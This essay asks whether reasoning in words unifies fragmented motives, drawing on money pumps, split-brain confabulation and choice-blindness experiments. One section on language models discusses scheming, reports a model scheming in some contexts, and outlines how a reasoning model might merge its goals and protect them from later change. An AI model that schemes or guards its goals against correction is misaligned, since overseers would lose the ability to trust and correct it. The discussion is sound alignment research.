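# Human verbal reasoning and the persistence of fragmented motivation

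## What it would mean for reasoning to make goals coherent

An agent has fragmented motivation when its behaviour comes from several partly independent dispositions that no single set of goals governs. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied this in people, mostly under other names, such as weakness of will, failures of self-control and preference reversal. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swears that he will never again risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. He could probably defend giving up against any objector. On the way to the shop, he could also explain the lapse rather well by saying that the day went badly, nicotine is addictive, and one packet will make no difference. He may be sincere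 both times, and his explanation may even be accurate, but he still buys the packet.

Schelling wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves in a contest for control, and added that he meant nothing mysterious by it. A story from his boyhood shows such a contest without the complication of addiction. After seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he resolved to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. In the night he woke cold, cursed the warm boy who had made that decision, and resolved to restore the blanket the next night. But at bedtime he was warm again, and he always left the blanket off. Both selves had reasons and could have stated them. The dispute is over whether verbal reflection, meaning reasoning in words (aloud, on paper or silently) about what to do or why one did it, can bring two such selves to want the same thing, or whether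 it only gives each one better arguments for what it already wants.

### Three senses of coherence

A person's goals can be coherent in at least three ways. *Choice consistency* means that the person's choices agree with each other, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C does not also prefer C to A. *Word-deed agreement* means that people act in line with what they say they value, believe or intend. *Long-range unity* means that behaviour is organised around the same goals across situations and over time. The smoker lacks the last two, but he might pass any test of choice consistency that an experimenter could run in one sitting.

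An example about coffee shows that the three are different. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines a drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar but can taste a difference of two. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, and when they taste different, she prefers the sweeter one. So she prefers one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one, which is a cycle.

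Suppose three customers face these cups. Ana ranks them sweetest first and never contradicts herself, though she says she is cutting down on sugar, and next week in another café she will rank them the other way round. She has choice consistency at each sitting and nothing more. Ben's choices form the cycle, but before each one he announces what he is after (less sugar, less sugar again, then taste) and picks accordingly. His words match his actions, though next week he will announce and follow a quite different aim, such as saving money. Cleo's choices form the cycle too, and she insists that she never thinks about her weight, but for years her shopping, her meals and her evenings at the gym have all served to keep it down. She has long-range unity, even though her account of herself is false and her choices among the cups are slightly inconsistent, which does that unity no harm.

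Measuring one of these properties therefore tells an experimenter little about the others. Long-range unity matters most for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation, but it is also the hardest to establish, because it requires observing the agent in many situations over a long time. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a further difficulty. An observer has to decide how finely to specify a goal, and the same behaviour may fit a broad goal and a narrow one equally well. Cleo's behaviour, for example, fits "stay thin", "stay healthy" and "look the way I did at twenty".

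### The money pump

Choice consistency has the most exact theory behind it. The best-known device in that theory is the money pump, a series of trades in which anyone whose preferences run in a circle loses money. Gustafsson's version involves a dean, a new professor and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. He starts with A, then pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

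A professor who foresees the offers can stop the pump by reasoning backwards. At the third offer he would pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second would leave him with A minus some money, which he likes less than C. He therefore refuses the second offer and keeps C. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers so that foresight itself produces the loss. In the professor's case, the dean would explain all the offers in advance. The professor can pay $20 now to keep A for good. If he declines, the dean will offer to exchange A for B, and if he declines that, to exchange A for C. He would accept the last offer because he prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less $20 and B, so he pays if his preference for A over B is worth more than $20 to him. He could have kept A for nothing by declining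 all three offers.

A college student went through something close to this in May 1968, when the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein questioned him about two bets from an experiment he had just finished, according to Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. The transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the terms of the bets and his bids, and the averages in the table follow from the odds.

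| | Win | Lose | Average value | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points, chance 11/36 | 150 points, chance 25/36 | about 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points, chance 35/36 | 100 points, chance 1/36 | about 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He consistently bid more for bet A but chose bet B when he had to pick between them. Lichtenstein took him through a series of trades in which he agreed to pay 550 points for A, exchange A for B, and sell B for 401, which left him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He noticed the loss at once, laughed, and conceded that the pattern "ain't so good". The simplest repair was to lower his price for A to 399 or less, but he said he would do that only to look rational. He would be no happier playing A, either. By the end he allowed that he might change something, but he had not settled on what.

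Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, because their structure alone can make an agent pay for what it could have kept for free, even when the agent isn't ignorant of anything relevant. It doesn't follow that the agent will lose anything. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that someone has to know about the cycle and be able to exploit it through trade. He also points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member's own preferences are coherent, and that such companies survive fierce competition.

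It is equally hard to infer a single goal from the absence of a money pump. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* considers an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. No single utility function (a scale that assigns each outcome one number for how much the agent wants it) describes that agent. Yet it can escape every pump aimed at such gaps in its preferences by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson maintains that rationality rules out these gaps, but even if he is right, that does not establish what an actual agent will do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) denies that rationality requires coherence, and adds that coherence alone would tell an observer little. Bales's reason is that any behaviour counts as maximising expected utility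 if probabilities and utilities are free to vary. Even the smoker's behaviour qualifies if a cigarette at nine in the evening and a cigarette at midnight count as different goods.

### Three jobs that reflection might do

Through reflection, a person might report the causes of an act, control the next act, or change the lasting dispositions that produce later acts. The student's half-hour shows how much a person's success at these three can vary.

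He explained his answers well. He chose B because it was close to a sure thing, whereas A would probably lose. His price of 550 seemed about right to him because A gave him roughly one chance in three of winning, and a third of 1,600 is 533. If this explanation is accurate, he used one heuristic (a rule of thumb that an agent follows in some situations without deriving it from a goal) to set prices by the size of the prize, and another, operating independently, to make choices by the chance of losing. But his explanation could also be a plausible guess made afterwards, as happens in choice blindness, where people give reasons for having picked an option that they rejected. We can't tell from the transcript which it was, because nobody had an independent record of what caused his answers.

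He was worse at controlling his behavior. Before the last trade, he remarked that he was losing money, and then he agreed to the trade. Schelling's examples are more encouraging, though the people in them do not rely on argument alone. People put the alarm clock across the room. One corporate dining room took lunch orders at 9:30, when breakfast was recent and resolve was highest, and served only what had been ordered. People devised these arrangements by reasoning, so reflection did govern their conduct, but it did so by removing an option in advance. Schelling's Tanner lecture, *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, recommends such measures for acts about which a person's preferences at the time differ from those they held before the decision arrived. The measures do not remove that difference, since someone who has to cross the room to silence the alarm still wants to stay in bed.

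Reshaping would remove the difference itself, which the student resisted. He could imagine writing down 399 but could not make it his real price. Other people do seem to manage something similar. *Value systematization* uses its title as the name for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Its clearest example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. A milder example is someone whose various worries about damage to nature grow into an identity as an environmentalist. These are illustrations without measurements behind them. They also do not show that explicit reasoning caused the change, since someone might argue their way to utilitarianism and go on living exactly as before.

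### Language models that reason in text

The same questions now arise for language models, which are programs that learn to continue text. They increasingly work as agents, running commands and using other software over many steps. Before it answers or acts, a model often writes a *chain of thought*, text that it then reads back as input and that is its closest equivalent to verbal reflection. *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?* (2026) describes this as turning a single prediction into a computation with several steps, and lists variants that alternate reasoning with actions such as tool use.

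Developers first got chains of thought by prompting models for them, and later by training models on written examples. They have since moved towards *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, as *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts. The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, typically in mathematics and code, and training strengthens whatever reasoning and actions led to reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second model. Training might strengthen a wish for high reward, an interest in passing tests, or a rule as narrow as closing every open bracket. When these produce the same behaviour in training, the reward does not distinguish between them.

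*Scheming* is covertly pursuing a goal that the overseers do not share while appearing to cooperate; *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines it more briefly as covert misalignment. A schemer seems to need more coherence than a merely useful model does. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith tentatively argues that a helpful assistant could run largely on a "tangled kludge" of local heuristics, whereas a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its goal, and be ready to stop when it no longer does. But *The behavioral selection model* cites Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, which schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for its own harmlessness in others. So a model with fragmented goals can still scheme, though one with the same hidden goal in every context could carry a single plan from training into use.

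The hypothesis is that reasoning in text could turn a model's heuristics into goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes how this could happen. An agent that has learned to trace each subtask back to its purpose eventually asks why it follows the user's request at all. It finds no explicit answer, because its top-level goals exist only implicitly in its trained habits. It may then conclude that those habits imply many different goals and that it should merge them into one. Once it notices that goals compete for time and resources, it has a reason to rank them and to protect the ranking from later change. These conclusions last only if the model can carry them forward in memory or if further training builds them into its weights, the numerical settings that determine how it responds. *Value systematization* describes the training route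 and gives an unwelcome example, in which a taste for emotional connection with people and a habit of appearing trustworthy might merge into the aim of gaining influence over them.

In September 2025 the essay's author could find no experiment that tested this directly. The evidence on related questions is mixed, and inconsistent preferences are easy to find. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes models that prefer A to B and an improved A to A, yet prefer B to the improved A. There are also theoretical reasons to expect either outcome. According to *The behavioral selection model*, narrow heuristics are fast and reliable in familiar settings, while broader motives do better where the model has no ready rule. That account left out reflection, and its sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that reflection might be the main cause of what AI systems want.

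Humans are the obvious comparison because they are the only other agents known to reason in words, and psychologists have tested them for decades. They also mix planning with impulse. Carlsmith places them somewhere in the middle of the range, able to work out how to do an arbitrary task they have never tried, but also liable to reach into the cookie jar without having decided to. If reasoning in words tended by itself to bind impulses into stable goals, people should show the effect, since they have reasoned this way since childhood. The comparison could understate the effect in AI models, because training can write the results of a model's reasoning into its weights in a way that nobody can do to a brain. It could also overstate the effect, because *Value systematization* predicts that early general AI systems will face less pressure than people to simplify their values. Even among people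 the tendency looks uneven, since they work hard to make their moral views consistent but hardly anyone tries to do the same for their taste in food.

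## Split-brain patients and confabulation after brain damage

Researchers can check the explanations of a small group of people who had surgery for epilepsy against a known cause, which they can't do with the student's account of his bids. An experimenter can give an instruction to one half of the patient's brain, watch the patient carry it out, and then ask the other half why the patient did it.

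The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons cut it as a last resort to stop severe seizures from spreading between them. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that the operation has become quite rare. Many patients hold jobs afterwards, and Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, write that patients converse well, keep up their friendships and say they feel no different from before.

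### Instructing one hemisphere and questioning the other

Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual scene, so anything to the right of where a person is looking goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can speak. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) had a patient sit about a metre from a screen and look at a dot in the middle. A projector showed a word to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, which was too short for him to turn his eyes towards it. In an intact brain, the callosum would pass the word to the other hemisphere almost at once. In the patient, a word on the left reached the right hemisphere but did not cross to the left, which controlled his speech, so he could not name it.

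Much the same happens with touch. A patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed cannot say what it is, but he runs it through his hair when asked to use it.

Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients in the 1960s. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), he recounts the best-known test, from the late 1970s. The patient, a boy known as P.S., had to choose from a set of cards the one that went with a picture he had just seen. His left hemisphere saw a bird's foot, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. His right hemisphere saw a snowstorm, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux then asked him why his left hand had chosen the shovel. The reason was the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen it. He replied that you would use the shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

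Patients give similar answers when the right hemisphere receives a command. In the version in Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, the experimenter flashes "Walk" to the right hemisphere, and the patient sets off. When asked why, he says, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient who stood up in response to a command to the right hemisphere and said he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

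Gazzaniga inferred from answers like these that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that constructs causal explanations of whatever the person does. The speaking hemisphere had no access to the snow or the command, yet the patient immediately gave a reason based on what that hemisphere could see or reasonably assume. So the process that supplies reasons can work without information about the real cause. Gazzaniga also proposed that this process runs in everybody and gives people their sense of being a single agent.

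A guessing game devised by George Wolford supports the idea that the left hemisphere looks for explanations even where there are none. A light appears at the top of a screen on 80% of trials and at the bottom on the rest, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People try to work out the sequence instead. If they end up guessing "top" on 80% of trials and "bottom" on 20%, they are right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of trials, which is the score Gazzaniga reports for them. In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere settles on "top", while the left keeps looking for a pattern. Patients who have to explain what they are doing always come up with a theory.

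Gazzaniga has also written that the interpreter produces explanations "regardless of circumstances", which seems too strong. When only the right hemisphere receives a picture, patients typically say that they saw nothing rather than inventing a picture. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, TJ, who insisted that she felt nothing when an object was placed in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand by pointing with its thumb. Patients give false reasons mostly when they can see their own body doing something and someone asks them why, which implies that they had a reason. The patient who mentioned the chicken shed could see a chicken, a shovel and his own hand, so his explanation was quite a good guess, but he mistakenly offered it as knowledge.

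### Confabulation in amnesia and in denial of paralysis

Doctors had heard patients give fluent false accounts long before anyone ran these tests. Korsakoff's syndrome, which follows a severe lack of vitamin B1 and mostly affects heavy drinkers, leaves people barely able to form lasting new memories. Asked about yesterday, a patient who has spent weeks on a ward may describe a business trip in some detail and believe his account. Giving a false account of one's own conduct or past without intending to deceive is called *confabulation*. It also occurs after a burst aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, near the underside of the frontal lobes.

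Some of these patients act on their stories. The neurologist Armin Schnider has described a woman in hospital who was convinced that she had to feed her baby, although her child was about thirty years old. Her account was false, but it matched her aims. Confabulation therefore does not prove that a person's motivation is fragmented. A person can be wrong about nearly everything relevant to her actions and still pursue one clear goal, even though that goal no longer fits her real circumstances.

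Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia deny that they are paralysed and give false accounts of their own bodies. The condition usually follows a right-hemisphere stroke that paralyses the left side. A patient asked to raise her left arm may say that she has just raised it, that it is tired, or that her arthritis is bad today. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran let such patients choose between a one-handed task and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace. They tended to choose the two-handed task, fail at it, and choose it again. This suggests that they believe what they tell the doctor, since they also act on it. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* connects the condition with Gazzaniga's theory by proposing that the damage can cut the left-hemisphere interpreter off from information in the right hemisphere.

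The philosopher William Hirstein (2005), in *Brain Fiction*, argues that these conditions share two faults. Damage to a system for memory or perception produces a false claim, and damage to the frontal systems that would normally check such claims lets it through. He defines a confabulator as someone who confidently makes a badly grounded claim, believes it, and does not know that it is badly grounded but should. The need for both faults would explain why many people with dense amnesia say that they can't remember, and why many people with a paralysed arm know that it is paralysed.

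Split-brain patients fit this account less neatly. The surgery removes no memories and is not intended to damage the frontal lobes, so the chicken-shed answer might come from a normal checking system that had nothing to check against. But P.S. knew about his operation and knew that the experimenters were flashing things at him, so a more careful speaker might have suspected that the real reason was something he had not seen. If the checking system was normal, we can learn more about healthy people from split-brain cases than from amnesic ones, because less has gone wrong in them.

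### A dozen patients and a few good stories

The very large literature on split-brain patients is based on only a few people. Discover's *the last of the split brain patients* reports that about a dozen patients were the subjects of many studies. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) searched one database for the term and found 2,848 publications.

The patients also differ from each other and from everyone else. Corballis notes in *Visions of the Split Brain* (2010) that the early operations also cut the anterior and hippocampal commissures, two smaller bridges between the hemispheres, while later surgeons usually cut only the callosum. All the patients had epilepsy severe enough to justify surgery, and in some it started very early. P.S. had severe convulsions at about age two, with a focus in the left temporal region, where damage in infancy can shift language to the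 right hemisphere. His right hemisphere understood speech and could spell out answers, which LeDoux and colleagues had not seen in any other split-brain patient. They warned that his case showed only what was possible and should not be taken as the norm.

The right hemisphere has to understand a command such as "Walk" before it can make the patient walk, but Gazzaniga came to think that his first three cases had been unusual and that most right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. TJ made the correct gesture with her left hand for only 4 of 12 spoken requests, though she copied all 9 gestures the experimenter showed her.

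The spoken explanations are the weakest part of the record. None of these accounts includes the number of trials on which a patient gave a false reason, or the number on which he shrugged. Some of the examples sound more like jokes than causal theories. One patient drew a smiling face after "smile" had gone to the right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and when the experimenter asked why, he answered, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face around?" Another, whose hand had just given a thumbs-down to a third picture in a row, said, "Guess I'm antisocial."

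Bekir and colleagues are more careful with a recent example, which they call anecdotal. TJ could not arrange coloured blocks into a two-by-two square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. The researchers stopped this test after two attempts to spare her frustration. She then built five of six patterns correctly with her left hand, which makes poor eyesight an unlikely explanation.

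Drawings can also make it look as if a split-brain patient has combined information from both hemispheres when he hasn't. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky with a scraper underneath it rather than a skyscraper. The hemispheres had taken turns controlling the pencil, so the two words were combined only on the paper.

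### How much the operation divides

In the textbook account, a patient can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. Yair Pinto, Edward de Haan and their colleagues have found that patients often don't fit this account. According to the review by de Haan and colleagues, whose authors include people on both sides of the dispute, every patient tested so far can report that something appeared and where it was, anywhere in the visual field, with either hand or aloud. Most still cannot compare a shape on the left with one on the right. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and named them better when they appeared on the right, regardless of how the patient answered. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues conclude that automatic processes are split but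 conscious ones remain unified.

The two hemispheres might still share information in several ways. Nerve pathways below the cortex survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also cue each other through the body, for instance by tiny movements of the eyes or face. A patient called Joe did this openly. Experimenters flashed a digit to his right hemisphere and had him guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he reached the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that he may have known the digit all along and needed help only in finding the word, even though the exchange looks like two agents playing a game.

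Bekir and colleagues then tested a new group of patients in Germany, three of whom had lost the whole callosum (NR, TJ and LJ). A fourth, BT, kept about a centimetre at the back because the surgeon had to stop the operation when an artery became congested.

| Correct answers | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch located on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Touch located on the opposite hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
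| Fingers counted aloud, right visual field | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Fingers counted aloud, left visual field | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Objects named, right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Objects named, left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The three complete cases resemble the classic patients, and BT resembles a person who never had surgery. Some of the comparisons rest on very small numbers. In naming objects with the left hand, BT, whom the researchers count as integrated, and NR, whom they count as disconnected, differ by a single object, such as a spoon or fork. The touch results are much firmer, and TJ's drop from 26 out of 26 to 4 out of 30 is hard to dismiss.

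Brain scans from the same project match the behaviour. The 2025 PNAS study *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, found widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients who had kept some callosal fibres and extensive disruption in those who had kept none. The team suspects that BT's brain rerouted its signals during the six years between surgery and testing. But nobody tested him soon after the operation, so his hemispheres may never have been disconnected.

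The dispute was still open in March 2026, when both camps spoke at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). De Haan reported that two patients with complete sections could identify things across the whole visual field well above chance, however they responded, even when he counted only the answers they felt sure of. Michael Miller had given Pinto's task to some of the German patients while tracking their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. The two researchers tested different people, years apart in their recovery, so both may be right about their own patients.

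The chicken shed example requires only that the speaking side lacked the snow scene when P.S. gave his reason, so it doesn't depend on whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. Knowing that something had flashed on the left would not have told him why he wanted a shovel. But if a picture's identity can sometimes reach the speaking side, as de Haan's two patients suggest, then a patient's failure to name a picture is weaker evidence of ignorance than Gazzaniga thought. P.S. may have had the snow somewhere in mind without being able to put it into words.

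### Divided perception and divided motives

Most of this evidence concerns what the patients perceive. A person could fail to compare two shapes across the midline and still want the same things with both halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain should not count as a split mind until someone showed that each half assigned its own values to events and set its own goals and priorities.

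The most vivid evidence of conflicting aims comes from one of the first patients, whose doctors published her description in 1940. She would find herself opening a door with her right hand while pushing it shut with her left, or putting on a dress with one hand while pulling it off with the other. De Haan and colleagues place such episodes mainly in the period soon after surgery, before patients have learned to coordinate the two sides. It is hard to say how much these episodes involve conflicting desires. The left hand may push a door shut because it is carrying out a well-practised movement at the wrong moment, rather than because the right hemisphere wants the door closed. The patient herself blamed the muscles of her left side, but having this explanation did not stop the left hand from interfering.

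LeDoux and colleagues tried to meet MacKay's standard with P.S. They flashed words to each hemisphere and had him rate them by pointing to a number from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). The two ratings differed by at least four points for six of the words. He rated "mother", "sex" and his own name 1 through the left hemisphere and 6 or 7 through the right. About a month later, on a five-point scale of liking, the two hemispheres' ratings matched for 12 of 16 words. The researchers noticed that he was calm on the day the ratings agreed and aggressive and hard to manage on the day they did not. They suggested that the disagreement itself had made him anxious.

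Two afternoons of testing are poor evidence that the boy's hemispheres had two lasting sets of values. The difference between their ratings disappeared within a month, so it could have been a passing state in one hemisphere. The scale changed between sessions, as did the boy's mood, and there are signs that the right hemisphere did not use the first scale as intended, since it put "vomit" at 5 and so rated it better than "mother". Another patient, L.B., gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings through his right hemisphere that matched his spoken opinions exactly, including a neutral thumb for Nixon.

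P.S.'s choice of career is better evidence for a divided goal. When researchers asked his right hemisphere what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race" in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. Aloud, he regularly said he would be a draftsman, including shortly after the session. He had the whole alphabet to choose from, so a bias towards one end of a rating scale cannot explain the answer. Still, teenagers often have more than one ambition, and in the second rating session his right hemisphere had rated "drafting" a step higher than his left did. No one showed that either hemisphere ever acted to pursue its preferred career.

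Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly behave as one person. This long-term unity may be due to shared memories from before the operation, surviving nerve pathways, or having one body that can be in only one place. There is little reason to think the interpreter produces it. TJ talked as fluently as before, but her two sides stayed disconnected, whereas BT, who had a centimetre of fibres left, showed no division. This comparison covers only touch and sight, and nobody has run the equivalent for goals.

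Split-brain patients show that someone can give a prompt and plausible reason for an act without access to its cause, but studying them cannot establish how often other people do this. Sending a command to the mute hemisphere ensures that almost any reason the patient gives will be wrong. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum carries the command to the other hemisphere, so the person can usually give the true reason, such as having been told to walk. To estimate how often healthy people make up their reasons, an experimenter has to hide the real cause from them in some other way.

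## Experiments that hide the real cause of a choice

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop, told passers-by that they were running a consumer survey, and asked which pair was best and why. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They attributed their choices to the knit, the weave or the sheerness. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

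In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. They proposed that people asked to name a cause choose one that seems plausible, based on a theory of what usually makes people like or do such things. Since most people in a culture share these theories, people who didn't take part in an experiment should guess the same causes as those who did, and in several of their experiments this happened. People should also sometimes name causes that had no effect. In one experiment, a power saw ran outside the room during a film, and many viewers said the noise had lowered their opinion of the film, although they rated it no lower than viewers who had watched in quiet. On this account, a report can still be right if the theory behind it happens to be right.

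Critics thought the shoppers' answers proved less than this. Nisbett and Wilson themselves guessed that people examined the stockings from left to right and, out of a habit of shopping around, put off choosing until late in the row. In that case, a shopper who said the last pair felt finest may have been right about what decided her, even though that pair was no finer than the others. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the standard was unfair, because the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers, which no single shopper could do. A quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair by chance, so some of the 40% who chose it were presumably correct to say that position had not swayed them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added in 1980 that asking people afterwards about something they never attended to encourages them to guess, whereas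 people who think aloud during a task report their thoughts fairly well.

### The card trick

To get round the second objection, an experimenter has to know that the reason a particular person gives for a particular choice cannot be the real one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, did this with a trick from stage magic. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. The experimenter had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. He laid the cards face down and slid the hidden copy across the table, using his sleeve to cover the photograph she had chosen. The participant picked up the face she had rejected and explained why she had chosen it.

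The 120 participants, students and others with an average age of 26, each judged 15 pairs of faces. The experimenter swapped the faces on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. The researchers excluded two people who noticed a clumsily performed swap, which left 354 swaps. Participants showed some sign of noticing at the time on 46 of these (13%). The researchers called the failure to notice *choice blindness*. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often than people who had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how often people noticed.

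The 13% figure counts only the detections people revealed during the trials. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Including these later detections raised the total to at most 26%, even counting those of people who also picked out faces that had not been swapped. Stopping the interview after its first question about anything odd would have added only one detection. Because someone who catches one swap starts looking for others, the researchers also recalculated the rate without the trials that followed each person's first detection. In an earlier computer version with five swaps in 30 trials, this correction cut the rate from 32% to 20%.

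The researchers then compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave after undetected swaps. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the reasons were. People were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the reports. *Choice Blindness*, an overview from the same laboratory at Lund University in Sweden, adds that a later analysis of word frequencies and meanings also found very little difference.

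Some of the reasons were certainly false. One participant said she liked the earrings, though the woman she had chosen wore none. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held. Most reasons could have applied to either face. The reasons averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "She has a nice face and kind eyes", so there was little detail to compare. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people confabulate even about choices they really made. The similarity between the two sets of reasons does not establish this, because false reasons can resemble true ones.

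### Jam, morals, votes and pensions

Faces might be a special case, since people find them hard to put into words. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a stall in a Swedish supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and two teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a partition in the middle, so the experimenter could turn them over and serve a shopper the jam she had just rejected. Even when the flavours differed as much as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or the smells as much as mango and the aniseed spirit Pernod, shoppers spoke up at the time on no more than a fifth of trials. The researchers' generous definition of a detection also included shoppers saying that the second taste was somehow stronger or sweeter, without realising that it was a different product. Such remarks made up more than a third of all detections.

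*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their moral opinions are reversed, a swap that ought to be harder to hide than one between jams. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came away, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning beside their original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to read email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

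People noticed a little under half of these reversals, and most of those who noticed assumed that they had misread the question. When they did not notice, they usually argued for the new position, and 53% of all participants did so unequivocally at least once. Raters who saw only the transcripts could estimate quite well how strongly each speaker held the reversed opinion. The procedure may have encouraged people to accept the reversals, because after each statement the experimenter summed up the supposed view in a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that". To object, a participant had to contradict both his own handwritten answer and the experimenter.

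*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that applied the method to party politics before the 2010 Swedish election. Participants rated 12 policies on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as petrol tax and unemployment benefit. Meanwhile the experimenter filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. On average, he altered nearly seven answers per person and asked the person to explain about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of those. Only one of the 113 people in this group suspected that anyone had tampered with her answers.

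McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, studied pension choices, which are more consequential. They had 98 people in Ireland build portfolios of three to six funds from realistic brochures. In two of the five portfolios, they replaced one fund before showing the participant the portfolio on a screen. Participants noticed 24.5% of the swaps for a similar fund and 33.8% of the swaps for a fund with a quite different level of risk. The experiment ended for anyone who caught a swap, so the 24 people who caught the first never faced the second. If they would have caught that one too, the detection rate for the second swap rises to 50%.

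| Choice | Study | Noticed at the time | Noticed by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Johansson and colleagues | 13% | 26% at most |
| Jam | Hall and colleagues | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | Hall and colleagues | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | Hall and colleagues | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | Hall and colleagues | 49% | 50% |
| Election issues | Hall and colleagues | 22% | not given |
| Pension funds | McLaughlin and Somerville | 25% | 29–37% |

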